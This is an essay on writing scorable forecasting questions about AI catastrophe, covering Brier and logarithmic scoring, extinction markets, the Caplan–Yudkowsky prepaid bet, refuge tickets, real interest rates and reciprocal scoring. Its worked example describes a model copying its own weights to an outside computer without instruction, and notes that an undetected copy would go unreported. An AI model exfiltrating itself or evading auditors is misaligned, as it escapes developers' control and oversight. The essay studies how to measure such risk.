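# Writing forecasting questions about AI catastrophe that can be resolved and scored

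## What a forecasting question needs before it can be scored

A forecasting question asks how likely a stated event is by a stated date. Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments collect answers, check what happened once the date has passed, and pay or rank people by how close their probabilities were to the outcome. This method suits elections and economic statistics, whose results are public and available soon. It is much harder to apply to catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

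In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction; Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20%; and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers aren't comparable because they cover different periods and outcomes. Hubinger's runs to about 2036, Axios gives no date for Hinton's, and Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes that most people survive. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Hubinger considers current risks low, and the 10% applies to a future without proper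 safeguards. Axios also notes that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so it may not represent odds at which the speaker would bet.

When an employer surveys its staff about the chance of an AI catastrophe, they can shade their answers without penalty. A safety researcher may overstate the probability to win attention, and a product manager may understate it before a launch. Hubinger's post came weeks before a planned stock market listing, and some readers took it for marketing. Scoring answers and paying for accuracy discourage shading, provided that someone can eventually check the answers.

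### Markets and scores

A prediction market turns a question into a contract that people can buy. One contract in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* pays a dollar if the company goes public at between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. At one point a Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents. Leaving fees aside, a trader who thought the chance was 80% could buy Yes and expect to gain 11.7 cents a share, and one who thought it was 50% could buy No and expect to gain 12.7 cents. Such trades push the price towards the traders' collective estimate of the probability, weighted by the money they are willing to risk. The two prices add up to more than a dollar because sellers were asking more for a Yes share than buyers were offering. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the site displayed the midpoint between that and the 68.3-cent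 buying price, 65.5%, as the probability.

A scored forecast needs no trading. Each person states a probability, and the organiser later applies a formula. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting tournaments about threats to human survival, give the two standard formulas for a yes/no question. Here *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be correct:

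- Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)
- Logarithmic score = ln(*f*), from 0 (best) down to minus infinity

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they report their true belief. The proof is short. Suppose an employee believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The Brier score the employee expects is

2 × [*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²] = 2 × [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)].

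The employee cannot change the last term, and the squared gap between report and belief is zero only when *p* = *q*, so any other report makes the expected score worse. For the logarithmic rule, the expected score is *q* ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which rises until *p* reaches *q* and falls after that.

The table shows the score an employee who believes the probability is 10% can expect from reporting each of three probabilities. The last column uses a formula that looks just as reasonable, the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

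| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected plain distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.196 | −0.470 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.180 | −0.325 | 0.180 |
| 30% | 0.260 | −0.441 | 0.340 |

Under the plain-distance formula, the employee can expect a better score by reporting less than 10%, and the best score by reporting zero. A company that scored its staff this way would get forecasts of zero even from employees who put the risk at 10%.

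The table also shows why the choice between the two proper rules matters for unlikely events. Reporting 1% when you believe 10% barely changes the Brier score but worsens the logarithmic score considerably. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for this reason, and because a forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen scores minus infinity, from which no later success can recover. They argue against changing the formula to punish underestimates more, even if missing a real catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm. In their view, forecasters should supply an unbiased number, and the people who act on it should take that difference in harm into account, so they may decide that 1% is too much. A skewed formula would give management a number that mixed what staff believe with what staff think management ought to do.

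They favor scored polls over markets, though markets give traders continuous feedback through the price. Earlier research found polls more accurate on questions lasting months or years, and polls better show which individuals forecast well.

### The parts of a question

Markets and polls both depend on resolution, which is the decision that a question's answer is yes, no or void under rules the organiser fixed in advance. To be resolved, a question needs five parts: an event, a threshold, a deadline, a resolution source (the document, dataset or person that settles the answer) and a rule for ambiguous or void cases. For example, an AI developer could start with "Will one of our models go rogue soon?" and add these parts one at a time.

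1. The event has to be something an observer could see happen. "Go rogue" might mean lying to a user or seizing a power grid. The developer picks one meaning: a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company's control.
2. A threshold separates the event from near misses. The copy must be complete enough to run, no person may have instructed the model to make it, and copies made inside a planned safety test do not count.
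3. "Soon" becomes 1 January to 31 December 2027. Investigations take time, so the rules allow findings until 31 March 2028 about events inside that window.
4. For a resolution source the developer could name its own security team, but that team may have forecasts riding on the result. An outside auditor with access to the security logs is a better choice.
5. The auditor may be unable to tell whether a person gave the instruction. In that case three named outsiders vote. If no auditor ever gets access, the question is void and nobody receives a score.

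The finished version reads:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an AI model developed by the company place a complete, working copy of its own weights on a computer outside the company's control, without a person's instruction and outside a planned test? The answer will be based on the named auditor's report, published by 31 March 2028. If the auditor finds no such copy, the answer is no. If the auditor finds a copy but cannot establish whether a person instructed the model to place it there, a majority of the three named panel members decides the answer. If the auditor does not get access to the security logs, the question is void.

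Even this leaves gaps. A copy that the auditor never detects produces a "no", so strictly speaking staff are forecasting detected copies.

Even experienced professional question writers run into the same trouble. On 3 January 2026 the United States bombed Venezuela, sent in special forces who captured President Maduro, and announced that it would run the country, a statement it later walked back. Traders on Polymarket had bet on whether the US would invade, and the forecasting column *Mantic Monday* describes the dispute that followed. The rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The market resolved to no because the raid did not seem aimed at holding territory, and people who had bet on yes were unhappy. Nobody disputed the main facts, only the intent, which the wording had made decisive and which no resolution source could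 observe directly. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes another market, which stalled in June over whether an interim agreement satisfied the word "permanent". Questions about AI are full of words that are similarly open to dispute, such as "autonomous" and "deceptive".

The resolution source can also fail. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which resolved using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before resolution, the map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid out on yes, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute disowned the change and fired a staff member. There is a similar risk when a question about AI depends on an incident report written by an employee of the developer.

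Two honest sources can also give different answers to what looks like the same question. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a proof-checking language, verified it. A question on whether anyone would prove the hypothesis by the end of November therefore resolves to yes if it names that community as its source, and to no if it names the award of the million-dollar prize for the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued two weeks after the announcement, says that the prize rules seek broad acceptance that comes from understanding as well as correctness, and defends taking time over the evaluation.

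### Three obstacles

Careful drafting removes ambiguity but leaves three other difficulties. These arise from the target outcome itself, meaning the catastrophic or distant event that people are really uncertain about.

A contract that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its holder, because it pays nothing if humanity survives and nobody is left to collect if it doesn't. Its price is therefore a poor measure of what traders believe, and scores are distorted for the same reason. This problem arises only with outcomes that destroy the forecasters or the means of paying them. Bets on a disaster that killed a million people could still be settled if banks and courts survived.

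Delay is a problem even when people would survive either outcome to score the question. Hubinger's estimate would not resolve until 2036, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs an answer within weeks. Waiting may also make the forecasts worse. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock, a psychologist known for forecasting tournaments, which found that people who get late feedback make bolder forecasts driven by their favourite theories. They also never get the repeated corrections that forecasters learn from.

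Rarity also makes forecasts hard to score. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to figures like Hubinger's because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Arithmetic supports the point about track records. Suppose one employee gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe this decade, another gives 1%, and none occurs. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so it favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 25 independent questions like this, all ending without a catastrophe, to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. Until then, the ranking can mislead, because if 10% is the right figure, the employee who said 1% still scores better on nine questions out of ten. Proper scoring rules give honest forecasts the best expected score, but an employee who cares mainly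 about topping this year's table has a reason to report a lower probability than they believe.

The objection shows that skill at forecasting AI catastrophe has to be inferred from skill at forecasting something else. It doesn't show that the 10% is wrong, or that people should stop stating such numbers, as Gold wants them to. A company has to act on some estimate of the risk whether or not anyone writes it down.

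### Rigour against relevance

The usual substitute for a question that can't be scored soon is a proxy question, which resolves sooner and is asked because its answer is evidence about the target outcome. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off in which questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are of debatable relevance, while those that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve. Commercial markets have mostly chosen questions that resolve quickly and cleanly. According to *Mantic Monday*, sport made up 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, and 37% on Polymarket. The same column lists questions that are central to important disagreements, including whether AI will be misaligned, and says each is too long-range, too conditional or too hard to resolve.

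People can agree on how a question resolved and still disagree about how much the answer bears on catastrophe, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who says that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky argues that the methods should carry over to anything a computer can test, including the improvement of AI itself. Someone who accepts that argument should now be more worried, but someone who thinks catastrophe depends more on what AI systems aim at than on how capable they are has learned much less from the same result.

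Karger and colleagues propose using a portfolio of questions rather than searching for a perfect one. It would include clusters of early indicators, each linked to the long-run outcome in its own way and overlapping as little as possible, so that one misleading indicator does less damage. It would also include questions that are clearly relevant but hard to check, which the organisers would score by how well forecasters predict one another's answers. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how quickly the link between near-term indicators and distant outcomes weakens, and that experts have to choose the indicators by judgement. Adding more indicators will not help if they all rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI goes wrong.

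Any attempt to get round the three obstacles therefore has to pass three tests:

- Does the question resolve in time, before the decision it should inform and while the forecasters can still collect?
- Does it reward honesty, given how the payments, the scores and the person who settles the answer work in practice?
- Does it track the target outcome, so that learning the answer would change a well-informed person's estimate of catastrophe?

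The question of whether AI kills everyone by 2036 is directly about the target outcome, but it resolves too late to inform any release decision, and forecasters who correctly answer yes won't be alive to be rewarded. The question about copied weights resolves within fifteen months and can be scored with a proper scoring rule. How reassuring a "no" from the auditor is depends on whether a dangerous model would need to copy itself and whether the auditor would notice if it did.

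## Markets on human extinction and bets paid in advance

People trade on human extinction even though nobody can collect on a correct Yes bet. Most of these markets are on Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and bet a play currency called mana. In June 2026, James Dillard's Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% with 814 traders.

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities for points, have given much lower numbers. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause, and in November 2025 the site showed 1% from about 1,700 forecasters. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) covers AI alone, and 76 forecasters put the probability at 2%.

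Forecasts on the same site can also be hard to reconcile. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of the two sites written in about 2025 that also covers smaller, survivable disasters, reports that Metaculus users put existential risk at 50% if general AI arrived between 2025 and 2030. Forecasters on the two sites gave roughly even odds that it would arrive by 2030. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, more than ten times the direct estimates. Different people answered different questions, and "existential risk" can include outcomes short of extinction, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

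### Why anyone buys Yes

One reason is that traders can resell their shares. A trader who buys Yes at 5% and sells at 10% makes a profit while everyone is still alive. Yudkowsky used this idea in a Manifold market that asks whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 but closes in 2027 without an answer, so traders are betting on how the price will move in the meantime. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found it at 13%, when an ordinary market on the same event stood at 5%. The incentive to buy No in the ordinary market may explain part of that difference, and Yudkowsky's market may also have attracted people who share his views. One weakness of relying on resale is that the last buyer holds a share that can never pay. The price depends on what traders expect later traders to think, and there is never an outcome to check it against.

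The markets also use play money, called mana, so people lose little by spending it to register an opinion or to show others that they take the risk seriously. A commenter on Kendiukhov's list of such markets in *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user, also compares them to polls and adds that buying No is unattractive because the money could earn more elsewhere. At Dillard's 14%, a No share costs 86 and pays 100 after 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. Few traders will bother to push the price down to zero for that return.

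A Yes bet on extinction could pay out in a few odd cases. A Manifold market on extinction by 2030 counts only biological humans, so if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, uploaded people who held Yes could collect.

A price of 14% therefore roughly reflects the opinions of people who enjoy trading on Manifold. Sudden price changes may be more informative than the price level, because traders hoping to resell have a reason to react to news.

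### How survival distorts a score

Scored forecasts have the same problem as markets. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is *p*, reports *q*, and will receive a logarithmic score after the deadline. If humanity survives, the score is ln(1 − *q*). If it doesn't, nobody receives a score, so the report makes no difference. The part of the expected score that the forecaster can influence is

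(1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The logarithm is zero when *q* = 0 and negative for any higher report, and the factor (1 − *p*) only changes the scale. Reporting zero is therefore best whether the forecaster believes 1% or 90%. Normally the expected score also contains the term *p* ln(*q*), which penalises reports that are too low, but extinction removes it. The Brier score has the same problem, because every proper scoring rule gives its best score on a "no" to a forecast of 0%, and nobody would be alive to score a "yes".

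The distortion also reaches questions that never mention extinction, if they resolve after a catastrophe could have happened. Take the question of whether an AI developer will lose control of one of its models by the end of 2035, and call that event X. An employee gives a 10% chance of doom by then, a 90% chance of X if doom occurs and a 20% chance of X if humanity survives. The employee's true probability of X is

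0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%.

But the employee gets a score only if humanity survives. The expected score is 0.9 × [0.2 ln(*q*) + 0.8 ln(1 − *q*)], which is highest at *q* = 20%. That is the probability of X given survival, although the organiser asked for the overall probability of X.

The table keeps the chance of doom at 10% and varies how closely X is tied to it.

| Chance of X given doom | Chance of X given survival | True probability of X | Report that earns the best expected score |
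|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| 90% | 1% | 9.9% | 1% |

The gap equals the chance of doom multiplied by the difference between the first two columns. A question with no gap is useless as a proxy because its answer gives no information about doom. The third row describes an excellent warning sign, but its scoring rewards forecasters who report a probability ten times too low.

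The practical remedy is to resolve questions and pay people early. If the chance of extinction before the payment date is 0.1%, the gap in the second row shrinks from 7 percentage points to 0.07. This problem barely affects a question about copied weights that pays out within fifteen months, but it could seriously affect one that pays out in 2036.

Markets also correct overestimates of extinction risk more effectively than underestimates. Traders who overestimate the risk and keep betting on it lose money year after year, so they revise their views or run out of funds. Those who underestimate it profit every year until the catastrophe, when it is too late to learn from the mistake. Even if some contracts paid out afterwards, they would correct these traders only once.

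### Paying the pessimist first

Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, but a bet can avoid this problem if the sceptic pays the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can then use the money before any catastrophe, and repays a larger sum if none happens.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet (Caplan, 2017). Caplan, the sceptic, paid $100, and Yudkowsky or his heirs owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if an AI takeover left some people alive. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

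To find the break-even probability, let *R* be the number of inflation-adjusted dollars that the pessimist must repay for each dollar received, and *G* the number that a dollar would grow to in ordinary investments. A dollar today is then worth *G* dollars at the deadline. The pessimist expects to repay (1 − *p*)*R*, since the debt disappears if the world ends, so the bet is worth taking when

*G* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which means *p* > 1 − *G*/*R*.

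Here *R* is 2. If investments grow by 40% after inflation over the thirteen years (about 2.6% a year), *G* is 1.4 and the break-even probability is 1 − 1.4/2 = 30%. A pessimist who spends the money at once gains from the bet if they put the risk above 30%.

Caplan's acceptance of the bet implies that he puts the risk below 30% only if he would otherwise have spent the $100. If he would have invested it, doom would make the investment as worthless as the bet. He then only has to compare what he gets if the world survives, $200 from the bet or $140 from the investment, and the bet looks good however likely he thinks doom is. Caplan comes close to saying this when he describes the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030. He also says he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

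We can infer little more from Yudkowsky's side of the bet. In a comment under the announcement, he said that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on survival. He warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet with steeper terms. He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same 2030 deadline. With less than four years to run, *G* at the same growth rate is about 1.1, which raises the break-even probability to 45%. Colbourn had made a similar bet in 2024, when an opponent gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI in return for Colbourn's promise to pay twice that sum, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survived 2027. Colbourn thought extinction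 by then was about as likely as not, while his opponent put the risk at around one in ten million a year. The terms suited them both, as they would almost any two people whose estimates fell on opposite sides of the break-even probability.

Default is a serious risk for the sceptic. In the 2017 bet, a 30% chance that Yudkowsky never pays would cut Caplan's expected repayment from $200 to $140, which he could have made by investing his $100 instead. So a sceptic who turns down the bet may fear doom or may only doubt that the borrower will repay. A commenter on the 2017 bet pointed out that the two are connected, because someone who expects the world to end soon has less reason to keep money for afterwards. Collateral would protect the sceptic, but a pessimist who must set aside $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the end than they had without the bet.

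The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan. Financially, it is almost the same as a loan at 19% a year above inflation, the rate at which $250 doubles in four years. A pessimist who could borrow $250 from a bank at 8% above inflation would owe $340 after four years instead of $500. Colbourn has said that he couldn't get a bank loan because he lacked a steady income, and that he mainly wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the risk.

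Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to do so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030, but a weak one to someone who gives it a 10% chance. If savings earn about 2.4% a year above inflation, that person gains from a four-year loan only if it costs less than about 5.1% a year above inflation, and unsecured personal loans usually cost more. They would also still owe the debt in the nine cases out of ten where extinction doesn't happen. Prepaid bets would therefore be a poor way for an employer to tell staff who believe 10% from those who believe 1%. The difference in the loan rates the two groups should accept is so small that an employee's need for cash could easily outweigh it.

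These bets also don't combine into a market price. A market works because traders exchange identical contracts that they can sell to anyone, but a prepaid bet is a personal debt whose value depends on who owes it. If people traded such debts, the price would depend on interest rates and the borrowers' finances as well as the risk of extinction.

### Refuge tickets

The economist Robin Hanson looked for something people could trade that would stay valuable until very close to extinction. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggested tickets to a shelter. He imagined a mine stocked with years of food and power and always occupied by about eighty people, thirty of them amateurs. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateurs' places for a stated period, so the holder would already be inside if disaster struck during that time.

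Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and buyers' wealth. *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson's fuller version on Overcoming Bias, corrects for this by pairing each refuge with a resort that is about as comfortable but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets that traders would exchange for one refuge ticket would indicate the danger. Suppose a week at the resort costs $500 and the same week in the refuge costs $1,500. The extra $1,000 implies a 0.1% chance of a disaster that week if buyers value protection during one at $1 million, but a 0.01% chance if they value it at $10 million.

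The ratio alone therefore doesn't give a probability. Comparing two ratios is more useful. Hanson proposed some tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, such as a geo-engineering programme, and others that are valid only if it doesn't. If a refuge ticket trades for fewer resort tickets in the first group than in the second, traders think the policy makes disaster less likely.

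Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that nobody would honour the tickets, because in a real emergency the guards would let in their own families first. Hanson replied that prices would still be useful if there were a substantial chance that the refuge would honour a ticket, and that broken promises would distort comparisons between policies only if the policy made them more or less likely. That answers the objection reasonably well for comparisons, but the absolute level of risk is still hard to infer from prices.

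A more damaging problem for AI is that refuges save people in some disasters and not in others, as the Tehom blog (2011) pointed out. A ticket is worth extra only in disasters that kill people outside and spare those inside. Hanson's setup suits pandemics and nuclear war, but an AI capable of killing everyone else on Earth could probably reach eighty people in a mine. If traders expected that, the price of a refuge ticket would not rise as they became more worried about AI.

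### Real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the bond market, where very large sums are already at stake, should reflect expectations of AI catastrophe without anyone having to write a question. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon, or if they expect AI to make them far richer. If savers lend less, borrowers have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

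The standard formula is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer consumption to stay steady over time. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some people expect from advanced AI gives 31%. The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not see a high probability of either explosive growth or extinction over the next 30 to 50 years.

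The rule gives a much weaker signal for moderate estimates of doom. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year, which enters the formula through *ρ*. If every investor adopted Hubinger's figure and nothing else changed, real rates would rise by roughly one percentage point. The 30-year rate had been below zero as recently as March 2022, so it had moved by more than one point within a year. Low rates are good evidence that investors weren't expecting near-certain doom, but we can't infer much from them about whether investors put the chance at 1% or 10%.

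Rates have since risen. According to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026), the 30-year real yield reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the US Treasury brought back 30-year inflation-protected bonds in 2010. The rise has many possible explanations that don't involve extinction. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows jumps in real rates after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war between the US and Iran. A Reuters columnist points to spending on AI, which raises demand for borrowing even if nobody fears the technology.

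Yields also don't respond to AI news as the theory might suggest. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the investment manager PIMCO, reports that long-term yields tended to fall around large model releases since 2023. This could mean that investors expected less from AI after each release. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another reading, in which investors expect AI to improve growth modestly, so they see government debt as safer and accept a lower return on it.

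The main objection to the argument is that the real interest rate seems to reflect ordinary savers' views on AI doom more than those of the best-informed traders. An investor who foresees doom can bet that rates will rise, but the profit is worthless if it arrives with the catastrophe. Chow and colleagues reply that such an investor can profit if rates rise beforehand, or can borrow cheaply now and spend the money. But the first option requires other people to become worried in time, and the second moves rates only if a great many people do it, because even a very rich person can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings.

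Even the direction of the effect depends on the type of catastrophe. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that economists expect real rates to fall if a disaster would destroy wealth but leave people alive, because people save more as a precaution. They found almost no research on how extinction risk affects rates, and rely on evidence about individuals' risk of death. In Malawi, a new life-extending AIDS treatment led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see. But a genetic diagnosis is personal and nearly certain, and few savers are nearly that confident about AI.

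### Asking the survivors

Another approach is to ask people in the future how great the danger was. The creator of one Manifold market has promised to poll experts in 2100, if humanity lasts that long. The experts will say what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a worse fate, before 2075. In September 2025 the market stood at 38%, though only 17 people had traded.

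The advantage is that the answer can be high even if humanity survives. Historians can conclude that the Cuban missile crisis was extremely dangerous even though no nuclear war followed. A trader who believes the risk is serious can therefore buy Yes and hope to be paid, or at least to sell to someone who expects the same.

Commenters on the Manifold page raised hindsight bias, since people who came through safely may decide that they were never in much danger. One of them also pointed out that the poll can take place only if there was no doom. This second problem would remain even if the experts were perfectly fair and well informed. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is fairly safe, with a 2% risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. The right estimate today is the average, 26%. But the safe worlds survive 98% of the time and the dangerous ones only half the time, so about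 two-thirds of the worlds that hold the poll are safe ones. If the experts in each world correctly identify the risk they faced, their average answer is

0.66 × 2% + 0.34 × 50% ≈ 18%.

A trader who understands this should price the market at 18% while believing the probability is 26%. This distortion is much smaller than in a direct question about extinction, where the rewarded answer is zero. An organiser could try to correct for it, but the size of the correction depends on how likely the dangerous worlds are, which is what the market was meant to estimate.

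The selection problem disappears if a question covers only worlds in which humanity survives. Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to this?* is about the causes of survival, and its possible answers include restricting access to the weights of the most powerful models. Survivors are the right people to judge those causes, and traders lose nothing by ignoring worlds in which humanity dies out. The answers could help a developer choose between safety measures, but they would not show how likely survival is.

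## Scoring forecasters against each other when no answer will come

An organiser who can't wait for the answer can still compare each forecast with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to do this for questions that resolve too late or can never resolve, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved. Forecasters collect their prizes within days, so the scoring no longer favours a forecast of zero for extinction. But people who are paid for agreeing with each other may have little reason to forecast accurately.

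### How reciprocal scoring works

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, ideally superforecasters (generalists who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments), and splits them into two groups that have no contact.
2. The members of each group research the question, share what they find within the group and submit individual forecasts.
3. The organiser works out the median forecast of each group.
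4. Each forecaster gets a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their own forecast and the other group's median.

Suppose the first group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, and we score members of the second group against that median instead of the true answer. A member who said 5% is off by one percentage point. One who said 16% is off by ten and receives a penalty a hundred times as large, because the penalty is the square of the error.

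Whether forecasters should report what they believe depends on what they expect the others to report. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. The organiser doesn't know that careful work leads to 500 million, because the exercise is meant to find that out.

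An equilibrium is a set of answers in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If all three say 0, Bob would lose the prize by switching to 500 million, so he stays at 0. The same is true if all three say 100 million or all three say 500 million, so there are three equilibria. All have the same prize, and the least accurate one takes the least effort.

Karger and colleagues add assumptions to rule out the lazy answers. Anna always does the work, and the prize is large enough to justify it. Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game is like Anna. Everyone also expects people who do the work to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million, and Karger and colleagues conclude that this is the only equilibrium left.

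That conclusion is slightly too strong. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, nothing Bob does can make the three answers match, so he has no reason to spend a week on modelling. Bob and Charlie can both stay at 0 and win nothing, and neither would gain by switching alone.

The median makes the problem worse. If Anna is in a group with eleven people who say 0, the median is 0 and her work affects nobody's prize. If the other group also says 0, all the lazy forecasters win the full prize. The method rules this out only if forecasters believe that more than half of at least one group will do the work, so it depends heavily on recruitment. Karger and colleagues also suggest requiring visible contributions to group discussions, having outside judges rate people's written reasoning, and hiding who belongs to which group so that friends can't coordinate their answers.

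### The experiment with ten short-term questions

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in Study 1, an online experiment on 4 and 5 June 2021. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, 1,284 members of the public remained. They also recruited 17 superforecasters.

Everyone forecast ten quantities for 30 June: COVID-19 cases in New York and India, COVID-19 deaths in India, vaccinations in the United States and India, the oil price, the S&P 500, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They gave five values for each quantity, ranging from their 5th percentile to their 95th.

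The researchers randomly assigned the members of the public to three conditions, each with five $100 bonuses. In one, the bonuses went to the people with the best Brier scores. In the reciprocal condition, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the superforecasters'. In the control condition, the researchers drew the winners at random.

The table gives the median person's error, so lower numbers are better. The unit is the standard deviation of errors in the control group, and zero is that group's average error. The control group's median is below zero because some very bad forecasts raised its average.

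| Condition | People | Error of central forecast | Error across all five values | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The reciprocal and Brier conditions performed almost identically on the central forecasts (p = 0.40), and both beat the control condition. Brier scoring did somewhat better than reciprocal scoring across all five values (p = 0.03).

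All ten questions had answers within a month, and the researchers gave participants a link to past data for each one. The simplest way to guess what superforecasters would say about the temperature in Central Park was to forecast the temperature. Lehmann (2025), who reviews more than 25 such methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, also points out that participants were predicting the answers of an elite panel instead of a second group like their own, and may have treated the panel as a substitute for the truth.

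The forecasts fit that explanation. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000. The median was about 122,000 in the reciprocal condition and 118,000 in the Brier condition, so the reciprocal condition was slightly further from the superforecasters. People in the reciprocal condition seem to have forecast the event without working out how superforecasters might see it differently.

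The superforecasters were also competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, so the exercise still rewarded accuracy about real events. But two groups forecasting extinction by 2100 can be scored only against each other. Study 1 is good evidence that a reciprocal prize gets people to put in effort when forecasting the event is the easiest way to agree, but it doesn't test what happens when there is an easier way.

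### Pairing distant questions with immediate ones

In their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose attaching a reciprocal question to every distant one, which they call shadowing. An employee of an AI developer might answer this pair:

- What is the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050?
- What median probability will the other group give?

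The organiser can score the second answer the same week. An employee who disagrees with colleagues can honestly answer 30% to the first question and 6% to the second. The first answer still earns nothing for decades, so the organiser has to rely on the employee's goodwill for an honest one, but the employee no longer has to give up a prize to record a dissenting view.

Karger and colleagues hope that the quick feedback from shadowing will also make distant forecasts more accurate. They illustrate this by assuming that after *t* years, reciprocal forecasts keep a fraction 0.9^√*t* of their short-term accuracy and ordinary forecasts keep 0.75^√*t*. After 25 years, reciprocal forecasts would keep 59% of their short-term accuracy and ordinary ones 24%. No data support these rates yet, but they propose measuring them by checking how well reciprocal forecasts predict events one, two and three years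 later.

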